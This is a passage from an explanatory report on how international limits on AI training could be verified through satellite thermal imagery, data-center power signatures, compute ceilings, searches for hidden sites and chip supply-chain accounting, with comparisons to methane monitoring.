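A simple calculation supports the second study. If a 100 MW data center spread its heat evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 km, each square metre would receive about 0.3 watts. Sunlight typically delivers well over 100 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The Tokyo researchers calculate that warming on the scale the preprint reports would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release. Their lead author works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, so independent replication would be useful, though that affiliation doesn't affect the energy argument.

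Coarse thermal images therefore do not reliably show even whether a data center is on. The Tokyo study did not test images with 3.5 m pixels, in which a chiller can fill a whole pixel.

### Why a hot chiller gives only a rough load

It would be much more useful to know how hard a site is working, and here the physics resembles the methane calculation. The heat that a bank of fans carries away is

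H = m × c × ΔT

where H is the heat removed each second, m the mass of air that the fans move each second, c the heat capacity of air (about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT the rise in the air's temperature. To remove 100 MW with a rise of 10 °C, the fans have to move about 10,000 kg of air a second. If they move twice as much, the same 100 MW warms the air by only 5 °C. An analyst who knows the temperature but not the air flow could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

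Methane analysts have the same problem with the wind, but they can get a rough wind speed from a weather model. A data center's operator sets the fan speed, and nobody publishes it. A thermal camera also mostly measures the metal around the fans rather than the air coming out. Heat from cooling towers is even harder to measure, because much of it leaves as water vapor in air that may be only slightly warmer than its surroundings.

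Comparing images of one site over time should work better than estimating its load from a single image. If the same chillers are much hotter than they were last month, in similar weather and with the same number of fans turning, the site's load has probably risen. This comparison might distinguish a nearly idle site from a busy one. But each image captures only a moment, and the chips may be doing something else an hour later.

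### The rhythm in the power supply

Electricity use is a much better measure of load than heat, because a meter on the supply line measures it directly. The utility that sells the power has this reading, and the grid operator may have it too. Satellites do not provide it, and even the utility would have little data on a site with its own power plant.

Hourly readings of heat and electricity use reveal little about the kind of work a data center is doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that AI creates, compares training to a large, fairly steady industrial load, with thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Power use during training does, however, fluctuate widely from second to second.

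Large models are usually trained on many chips at once. Each chip takes a share of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results before starting the next batch, so none can move on until the slowest has finished. They draw less power during the exchange than during the calculation, and because they all pause together, the whole site's power draw falls and rises with each batch.

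*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second. Calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. If a single run filled a site with 100 MW of IT power, the draw would drop by about 30 MW and recover roughly every second. The grid review describes larger swings, in which many chips go idle at once and a facility falls from nearly full power to 20 or 25 percent of it within seconds.

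Inference has no such common beat. Requests arrive irregularly, and nobody knows in advance how much work each one will take. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers that found two phases. The model reads the prompt, then generates the answer piece by piece, and reading draws more power. But servers handle many requests together and keep adding and removing them, so the rises and falls in power blur together.

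The difference between synchronized and independent chips grows with the number of chips. Power swings add up when chips work in lockstep, so 10,000 chips produce 10,000 times the swing of one. If the chips fluctuate independently, their swings partly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, reaching about 100 times the swing of one.

Ordinary electricity meters are too slow to record these cycles. A billing meter typically reports the energy used over 15 minutes or more, which averages out hundreds of them. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, detection needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading covered a full second, the calculation and the exchange blended, and the method detected only 32 percent of training runs. Grid operators have faster instruments at some substations, but a verifier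 would normally have to install a suitable meter.

A battery between the meter and the chips can also hide the rhythm by supplying extra power during the calculation and recharging during the exchange, so the load on the grid stays flat. Operators have an innocent reason to install one, since power swings of tens of megawatts every second strain the grid. Smoothing doesn't slow the training, though the equipment is expensive and wears out. The verifier's best response is to move the meter between the battery and the chips. Another is to put a second meter on the battery, because its charging and discharging would follow the same rhythm.

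### How well power readings identify training

The best results on real hardware come from measurements taken very close to a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 openly available models or did one of 25 other activities, including idling. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model, which is limited by memory speed and draws power in a distinctive way.

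*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chip's built-in sensors, which report power, temperature and similar values about once a second. The data covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 of other kinds, and the classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. That accuracy is impressive for such infrequent readings, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones from permitted work.

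Neither method works from outside the building. Kimpson and colleagues ask what a single meter on the supply to the whole site could detect, which is closer to what a treaty verifier might have. Their method looks for the rhythm of training even when it drifts, as it does when chips overheat or the network slows down. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame it calculates how strongly the power oscillates at every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

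V = (1/N) × [sum of the line's strength in each frame − λ × sum of its jumps in frequency]

N is the number of frames, and λ sets the penalty for jumping from one frequency to another. A training run produces a strong line whose frequency changes slowly, so its path scores well. In noisy inference, the strongest frequency keeps changing, so a path that follows it incurs a penalty at every jump.

The method caught at least 96 percent of the simulated training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so a site that never trained would set off about three false alarms daily. The researchers therefore combine the windows before concluding that a site is training. The combined test produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

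These results rely on simulated power data. The training half of the simulation draws on published measurements of data centers and chips, but the researchers built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real readings. Most facility-scale measurements are proprietary, and the researchers can't test the method on a single chip because a single chip has no others to wait for. On the one chip they measured, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4 percent. Until someone measures power at a real site and knows what its chips were doing, the 96 percent figure shows only that the method works if the simulation is right.

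Even a perfect meter would detect only a regular schedule, which inference can also follow, for example when a company runs a large batch of test questions through a model overnight. The chip's own power controls can also produce a slow oscillation. Disguising the training made it harder to detect in all three studies, but usually also made it considerably slower or less efficient.

Training and inference may become more alike, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns will make power signatures less useful. In reinforcement learning, now a common part of training, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that computation is inference, although all of it serves to improve the model.

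### The same 100 megawatts, three ways

An outsider who knows a site's power can at least calculate the most training it could have done. Suppose a data center has 100 MW of IT power and ran for 90 days. The calculation below uses the earlier figures for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100 MW / (1,200 W × 1.74) | 47,900 |
| Peak speed | 47,900 × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
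| Time | 90 × 86,400 seconds | 7.8 million seconds |
| Most it could compute | Peak speed × time | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| At 40 percent of peak | 0.4 × 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The fourth row is a ceiling that no real site would reach, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The last row is more realistic for a busy site. The ceiling also depends on the choice of chip. It falls to 0.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the computing capacity per megawatt that Epoch AI gives for Google's first Omaha building, and rises to 2.2 × 10²⁷ with that of the third building. If the 100 MW figure came from counting fans, it could easily be wrong by another factor of 1.4.

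Suppose an agreement forbids any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator could have used the site in at least three ways during the 90 days.

| Use of the site | Total training | Largest single run | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run for all 90 days | 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No, more than seven times over |
| 74 runs of about 29 hours each | 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
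| Inference only | None | None | Yes |

The building and its fans would look the same in all three cases, and the heat and quarterly electricity bill could be much the same. Inference often leaves chips idle while customers are asleep, which might show up in hourly readings, but an operator with plenty of less urgent work can fill those hours. An observer with only satellite images could not tell whether the site had broken the agreement.

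An electricity meter would narrow the range somewhat. At full power, the computing equipment would use 216,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. If it used only 60 percent of that, a natural estimate of the ceiling would be 60 percent as high, or about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still eleven times the limit. The true ceiling could be higher, because chips often do more calculations per unit of energy when they run more slowly. Kimpson and colleagues warn that total energy use gives only a weak limit on how much computing could have been done when an operator is trying to mislead the verifier.

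The ceiling is more useful for ruling out small sites. With the same chips, even a perfectly efficient site would need about 5 MW of IT power to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A 1 MW data center could not exceed the limit by itself in that time, though it could contribute to a run spread over several sites. Thermal images could also help rule out a larger site by showing that it stayed switched off throughout the period.

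### Measuring from inside

For these reasons, most detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements put equipment or people inside the data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible layers of verification: features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It includes satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

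One proposal, compute accounting, works a little like a financial audit. The operator declares every large job it ran, and the verifier re-runs parts of some jobs on a computer that both sides trust to check that they were what the operator said. Power meters provide a separate estimate of total computing. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, too little is left for a large hidden run.

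If the accounts for the 100 MW site left 5 percent of a busy quarter's computation unexplained, the gap would be 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such accounts would be good enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁵. They would also have to cover more than one quarter, since a patient operator could spread a training run across the unexplained 5 percent of several quarters.

Network taps reveal more about a computation than heat or electricity use does, because they record the data that chips send one another. This worries operators, who don't want a rival government to see their models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a compromise in which the operator keeps the detailed records and gives the verifier only a commitment to them, so that the operator can't change them later. The verifier can then ask for a random selection of the records, which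 goes into a secure environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that a verifier could reliably tell from power use alone what work chips are doing when a well-funded state is trying to hide it, although they think temporary access to the operator's code would help. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. The verifier would then have to check the cables rather than interpret power readings.

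Most of these methods need years of development, and Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately if the host government lets them in.

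## Finding data centers that are small, unannounced or hidden

Meters and inspectors can cover only the data centers that someone has already found. An agreement that limited training runs would therefore need a way to search for the others. Methane monitoring has its clearest advantage over monitoring of AI compute in this kind of search.

### Two kinds of search

A methane search can start without a suspected site. TROPOMI's daily data are free, and on a clear day they show a very large release even if no one knew there was a pipeline there. An analyst can then look for the source with a higher-resolution satellite. For the smallest leaks, though, someone has to choose in advance where to point the satellite.

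Militaries look for ships in much the same way. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, a ship can turn off the system that broadcasts its position, but it can't hide all its radio transmissions. Satellites from the company HawkEye detect its radar beams and locate their source, and another satellite may then photograph the spot. Both searches depend on a signal that carries over a wide area and that few other things emit. A data center's heat is not such a signal, at least in coarse thermal images.

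People who track data centers mostly work in the opposite order. Epoch AI starts with news, company announcements, social media posts, other people's databases and its own earlier research, then buys images of the places they point to. For example, it first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, its analysts looked through images of the area until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. The analysts also find some sites by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

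Epoch AI searches satellite images one county or business park at a time, partly because of the price. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the resolution and the seller. At $15, a single pass over Texas would cost about $10 million and one over all the world's land about $2.2 billion, and the cheapest images may not be sharp enough to show fans. Skipping deserts would lower the total, and a government with its own satellites doesn't pay these prices, but a research institute does better to start with news reports.

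Recent images are also harder to get than old ones, which is a problem when the newest sites matter most. The sharpest commercial images come from a handful of companies that operate under government licences, so a buyer can't count on getting these images in a crisis.

Free satellite images can help find these data centers. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), a US advocacy group, recommends satellite images for monitoring data centers partly because they cost little and are updated often. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used Sentinel-2 to study the vegetation that builders had removed. Both start from known sites. To find unknown ones, one could flag every newly cleared plot in a country, but a data center at that stage looks like a warehouse, so the search would also flag many warehouses.

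### How much anyone has found

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. 404 Media quoted the figure correctly, but its headline about "hidden datacenters" could suggest that the other 85 percent was secret, when Epoch AI just hadn't located it. For 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 percent of deployed capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent, which leaves 21 to 70 percent outside the database.

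Much of that gap reflects Epoch AI's choices to concentrate on the United States, leave out most sites that opened before 2024, and prioritize the largest. The 96 data centers on its list have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 157 MW each on average. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. The industry as a whole is also not especially secretive. Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base* describes a commercial database that lists more than 13,000 data centers in 130 countries, although many of those will contain no AI chips.

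Partial coverage is also less useful for compute than for methane. The harm from methane is proportional to the amount emitted, so a regulator who found and stopped 46 percent of emissions would prevent 46 percent of the damage. But a developer could break a cap on training runs at a single undeclared site if it were big enough, even if a search had found 95 percent of the world's compute and missed only that site. The size of the largest site a search could miss is therefore a more useful measure than the share of compute it finds.

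### From 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, try to estimate that size. They divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: controlling known data centers, tracking new chips, and finding hidden capacity. They expect the third to fail first as the sites that matter get smaller. The table follows their analysis, which assumes about 1 kilowatt per H100. The last column adds the time a site would need to perform 10²⁵ FLOP if its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

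| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | As below, on a larger scale | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years |

The computing equipment in a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but it needs the kind of cooling plant that normally serves a much larger building. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

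At 1,000, the chillers are the same long boxes found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole data center fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units resemble those on 43 percent of US commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from better angles, but these still show only the outside.

Electricity use becomes less distinctive in the same way. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data center draws nearly the same power day and night. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines look similar in its records. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the US. A steady load of 100 kilowatts could be a cold store or a telephone exchange. The searcher would also need the utility's records, which a rival government is unlikely to hand over.

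The 10,000 figure is less certain than it looks in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument relies heavily on cooling towers and water-cooled plant, and many new AI sites have neither. The Stargate buildings in Abilene use air-cooled chillers, and the site is recognizable because it has many rows of them. If each chiller removed 1.5 MW of heat, a 10 MW site would need about eight, which might not look unusual compared with a large hospital.

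The figure also rests on a single test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier that sorts images by whether they show a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the sample contained, and the result means little without that number. A program that misses one large site in eight would still find all of them about 7 percent of the time if there were 20, but almost never if there were 100. The four misses are also weak evidence, since a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The results are consistent with a detection limit near 10 MW, but also with a gradual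 decline in detection that starts above 10 MW or ends below it.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although the upper end would be difficult. They use the number of chips with no known owner, perhaps a million, as a loose upper limit. They stress how uncertain this is, because public research can't show what intelligence agencies achieve by combining their methods.

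### Searching a million buildings

The account of Clymer's test also omits the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program mistakes for data centers. In a search of a whole country or continent, this rate matters more than the hit rate.

Suppose that a program examines a million large buildings, of which 1,000 are data centers above 10 MW. That is a plausible number for the world. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325, which was probably an undercount. The share of flagged buildings that really are data centers is

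D × h / (D × h + B × f)

where D is the number of data centers, h the hit rate, B the number of other buildings and f the false-positive rate. Let the program be perfect at spotting data centers, so that h = 1. Suppose too that 990 of the 1,000 are already known and 10 are undeclared. The last column gives the odds after the searcher has crossed off the known sites.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Flagged buildings that are data centers | Chance that a remaining flag is an undeclared site |
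|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 2% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% | 1 in 11 |

A false positive rate of 1 percent would be good. A program that flagged every building of modest size with a cooling tower would pick out about 3 percent of ordinary US buildings. In the 2025 methane test, even the methods that didn't use machine learning reported gas in 4 percent of the scenes that had none, though detecting methane is a different task.

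A government could check ten thousand false alarms. Buying a sharp image of each for $1,000 would cost $10 million, and a map would rule out most of the hospitals. But if an agreement allowed inspectors 20 surprise visits a year and they chose at random from the flagged buildings, they would have about a 2 percent chance of visiting an undeclared site. The list would have to be cut to a few dozen buildings before the visits.

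Baker and colleagues therefore think satellite images are most useful for finding hidden sites when inspectors can visit the suspected ones. They also suggest other ways to narrow the list of suspected sites. Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could point to an unknown site. Inspectors could also check a declared building's design for rooms that might hold undeclared chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear facilities.

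A second satellite image often shows whether a suspected methane plume is real, because a plume shifts with the wind while a pond that resembles methane stays in place. A second image of a finished building shows the same chillers as the first, so confirming that it is a data center requires a different kind of evidence.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, which they treat as independent. On that assumption, if each method wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings, both would flag only about 100 of the million, and the 1,000 data centers would outnumber these false positives ten to one. This estimate is too optimistic because the errors are surely related. A hospital, for example, has both big chillers and a steady electricity load because it never closes.

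Thermal images might help find data centers. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. However, they think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. If so, some of the data centers counted as correct detections in the table would belong to a bank or an ordinary cloud provider.

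Machines can search the whole world for some kinds of structures, so that isn't the obstacle to finding these data centers. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) searched for commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines, using high-resolution images from the second quarter of 2024. The project trained its model on sites marked in OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, and added a second model to remove false positives, which the paper describes as a considerable task in itself.

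Data centers are harder to recognize than wind turbines because they are plain buildings, and the equipment around them varies between companies and countries. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably pick out even the largest sites without knowing roughly where they are, and calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". Clymer's test suggests that this is slightly too pessimistic about the largest sites. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing to work on nuclear monitoring that uses machine learning to classify satellite images. None of these sources establishes how many false alarms a real search would produce, and an open test on a whole region would be an inexpensive way to find out.

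### What fits below the limit

A site at the 10,000-chip limit is large enough to matter because it could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, or in about 15 days if the run uses 8-bit arithmetic.

Some treaty proposals would start monitoring well below this size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals' limits, some of which are stated in FLOP per second. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Anthony Aguirre's proposal would forbid clusters above roughly 100,000 H100s and require a licence above 1,000. The proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would forbid clusters above about 10,000 and require a licence above 100. The strictest, a draft treaty intended to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, would monitor every cluster above 16 H100s.

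Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, which could sit in an office, and draw about 16 kilowatts, or 1/625 of the satellite detection limit. The number sixteen has some basis, because the same draft treaty would monitor training runs of 10²² FLOP or more, and sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization reach that in 18 days. Since satellites won't find these servers, enforcement would have to depend on declarations, on tracking chips from the factory, and on people who know about the servers and are willing to talk.

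### Why the limit moves

A tonne of methane released in 2030 will do about as much harm as a tonne released today, so a sensor that can detect 100 kg an hour stays just as useful as it ages. A 10 MW detection limit for data centers becomes less useful each year, because the same 10 MW can power more computing and each unit of computing yields more capability.

Because of the first of these effects, Epoch AI expects Google's last building in Omaha to have ten times the computing capacity of the first building on the same IT power. Both buildings would need roughly the same amount of cooling equipment, which is what an outsider can see.

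The second effect comes from better algorithms, which let a developer reach a given level of capability with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed halves every year. If training a model once took 10,000 H100s running for a month, training an equally capable one four years later would take 625 H100-equivalents for a month. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, that capacity would draw about 120 kilowatts. The project would have shrunk from a site that satellites can probably find to one not much bigger than the container.

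New training methods that need less communication between chips also tend to reduce the size of the site a developer needs, since a training run could be spread over several small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether policy could slow this decline in size, for example by banning certain research. Such a ban would be far more intrusive than photographing data centers.

The leading developers have moved well beyond 10 MW, though, and Colossus 2 has nearly a hundred times as much power. As long as the most capable models need the most compute, whoever trains them will need a site that is very hard to hide, while a project in a container will be reproducing what the leaders could do years earlier. This is reassuring if the aim of an agreement is to stop any state from secretly getting ahead. It is much less reassuring if the aim is to keep a particular capability, such as help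 with designing a pathogen, out of everyone's hands, because a hidden project that gains the capability years after the leaders still defeats that aim.

### A building stays where it is

The biggest advantage of searching for data centers rather than methane leaks is that there is more time to find them. A satellite that passes once a week has at most a 1 in 168 chance of catching a leak that lasts an hour, even in clear skies. A large data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and then runs for years. Even one usable image a month would give the searcher dozens of chances to find it.

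A searcher can also learn more from images taken during construction than from repeated images of a finished building. The Federation lists the order in which things appear, from site clearing and foundations to steel, roofing and finally the cooling equipment and substations. A building that looked like a warehouse in March may have a substation by September and rows of chillers by the following spring. An analyst could therefore rule out many false alarms by waiting, and might identify a site before its first chip was running. An agreement could protect this monitoring. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the parties commit not to interfere with each other's monitoring, as in the START nuclear arms treaties.

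But the searcher's warning time depends on the size of the site. A gigawatt campus gives years of warning, though the press tends to report sites that large anyway. Smaller data centers can go into existing commercial or industrial buildings, where there may be no cleared land or new steel to photograph. If someone installed 10,000 H100s in such a building, the first outward sign might be the cooling equipment, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could be finished a month after the chips were switched on.

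## Counting AI chips from factory to data center

A data center with 1,000 chips may look like any other commercial building, but somebody still had to make and sell the chips. This offers another way to look for hidden capacity. An analyst estimates how many AI chips exist, subtracts those with a known owner or site, and treats the remainder as a limit on what anyone could be hiding:

Hidden capacity ≤ chips made − chips traced

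Satellites contribute nothing to this calculation. The evidence comes from company accounts, production estimates, customs records and sales documents.

Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, is a simple example of the method. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, therefore counts 50,000 chips as allegedly missing. Nobody has publicly shown where they went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

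### Why the factory is a good place to count

Very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates CoWoS, the packaging process that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

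Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration would let a verifier follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. If tracking failed at a factory, production there could stop. They think a secret factory for frontier chips will remain infeasible for the next few years because it would have to be so large and complex.

Analysts can also check the chip count against the supply of parts. An H100 has five working stacks of HBM, so a million H100s need five million stacks. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a comparison between the number of parts implied by Epoch's sales estimates and industry estimates of supply. If memory makers had shipped far more stacks than the known chips could use, some chips might be missing from the count.

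Parts can still reach buyers they weren't meant for. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells supply-chain data, describes processors from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips. It also cites SemiAnalysis on how banned Samsung memory reached China. A packaging firm attached the memory to a cheap processor with weak solder so the buyer could remove it. Huawei reportedly stockpiled millions of stacks this way. A count of finished AI chips would have missed them, so a verifier would have to track memory as well.

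### Twenty million of what?

Koopmanschap and Barten take their totals from Epoch AI, whose ownership data run from 2022 to the end of 2025.

| Owner | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 77.7% |
| Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Others, known and unknown | 3.36 | 16.6% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

The figures labeled as chips are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total near 20 million. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent of total computing power, which matches the 1.12 million in the table.

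The difference between H100-equivalents and actual chips matters to anyone trying to find the chips. In Epoch AI's data, 147,645 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, equal only 46,554 H100-equivalents. Google's newer chips each have more capacity than an H100. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of them in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be over 3 million old chips or 400,000 new ones.

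The totals are also becoming outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that rate held through 2026, the world total would have roughly doubled by the end of September. The untraced remainder would have doubled too, unless analysts got better at tracing chips.

### What the remainder can and cannot rule out

Subtracting the traced chips leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten reduce this to a loose limit of about one million because they judge that much of the rest could also be traced, though they don't calculate how much. Even one million would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

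The estimates are also too rough to reliably show such a small remainder. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. The interval for Google's own chips alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that 1.4 million range is larger than the total supposedly unaccounted for.

These errors arise because Epoch AI mostly estimates chip counts from financial figures. For Nvidia, it divides revenue by an estimated average price. Google's reported order of 400,000 GB200 chips for about $15 billion implies a price of about $37,500 each. At that price, a billion dollars of revenue would mean about 27,000 chips. If the true price were $34,000, it would mean about 29,000.

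Epoch AI then uses Nvidia's statements and analysts' estimates to divide the chips among the big buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. An error of 5 percentage points in that share would shift 500,000 of every 10 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips between the big buyers and everyone else. Epoch AI puts the chips that the big buyers don't take into "Other", which includes smaller cloud companies, national laboratories and businesses that run their own models. Epoch AI hasn't itemized these owners, though most of them are not hiding.

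The delay between sale and installation adds another gap. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. So between 4 and 8 million could have been in warehouses, in transit or in half-built data centers, and an accountant can't easily tell those chips from missing ones.

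Ruling out a hidden site of 10,000 H100s, near the smallest that satellites seem to find, would require the account to balance to within 0.05 percent. Public estimates are far less precise than that. They are still useful because they are much better at showing that a large share of the world's computing power can't be hidden. For example, a secret project to match Google's capacity would need more computing power than the estimates leave untraced.

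This limit assumes that the traced chips are where they are supposed to be. The 15 percent of capacity that Epoch AI had located by then comes to about 3 million H100-equivalents, so at least 12.7 million had a known owner but no known site. The ownership data don't include which country the chips are in. If a government hid a cluster with the help of a large cloud company, the chips could still be counted as traced.

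Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so its ownership data doesn't identify who uses them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud services. Epoch AI's total of 1.12 million for China excludes these rented chips.

### Methane has no factory gate

Methane escapes from wells, pipelines, landfills, rice fields and cattle, and it has no serial numbers to track. Gas companies can compare the gas they buy with the gas they sell, but the difference includes metering errors as well as leaks. Most of the world's methane never passes through a meter. Because a complete count at the source is impossible, inventories rely on emissions factors.

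Only a few factories make AI chips, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and works for years. Verifiers stationed at the packaging plants could in principle count every chip. For monitoring, this is probably the biggest advantage AI compute has over methane.

Methane is also easier to total because emissions from different sources mix in the atmosphere. A satellite can measure the total over an oil region without locating any individual leak, which is how researchers discovered that estimates for the Permian Basin were too low. No such independent total exists for chips once they leave the factory.

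For China, the nearest substitute is an estimate of how much computing its AI industry needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents from workloads, close to a colleague's 2.7 million from shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access. The match is weak support for the colleague's figure, because the author admits to a lot of guessing and already knew the number the estimate was meant to check.

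Epoch AI has no inspectors at the factories, so its count is closer to a methane inventory than to a count at the factory gate. A factory-gate count would cover only new chips. Owners would have to declare the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold, so old chips would remain the easiest to hide. Their share of the total would shrink quickly while sales grew, but they could still perform as many FLOP as before.

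### Chips that reached China

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives smugglers a strong reason to falsify records of where chips go. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world total and a third of China's computing capacity. The top of the range is well above the one million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten suggest as a limit on hidden capacity, though smuggled chips go to many buyers and are unlikely to be in one cluster.

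Epoch AI makes two estimates and blends them. The first starts with alleged diversions and can be simplified as

Smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that really reached China / share of smuggling detected

The smuggling allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts that total for errors and for chips that never arrived, then assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent of all smuggling, which gives an estimate of 530,000. The detection rate is a guess informed by the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI gives it a range of 10 to 80 percent. A rate of 50 percent would halve the estimate.

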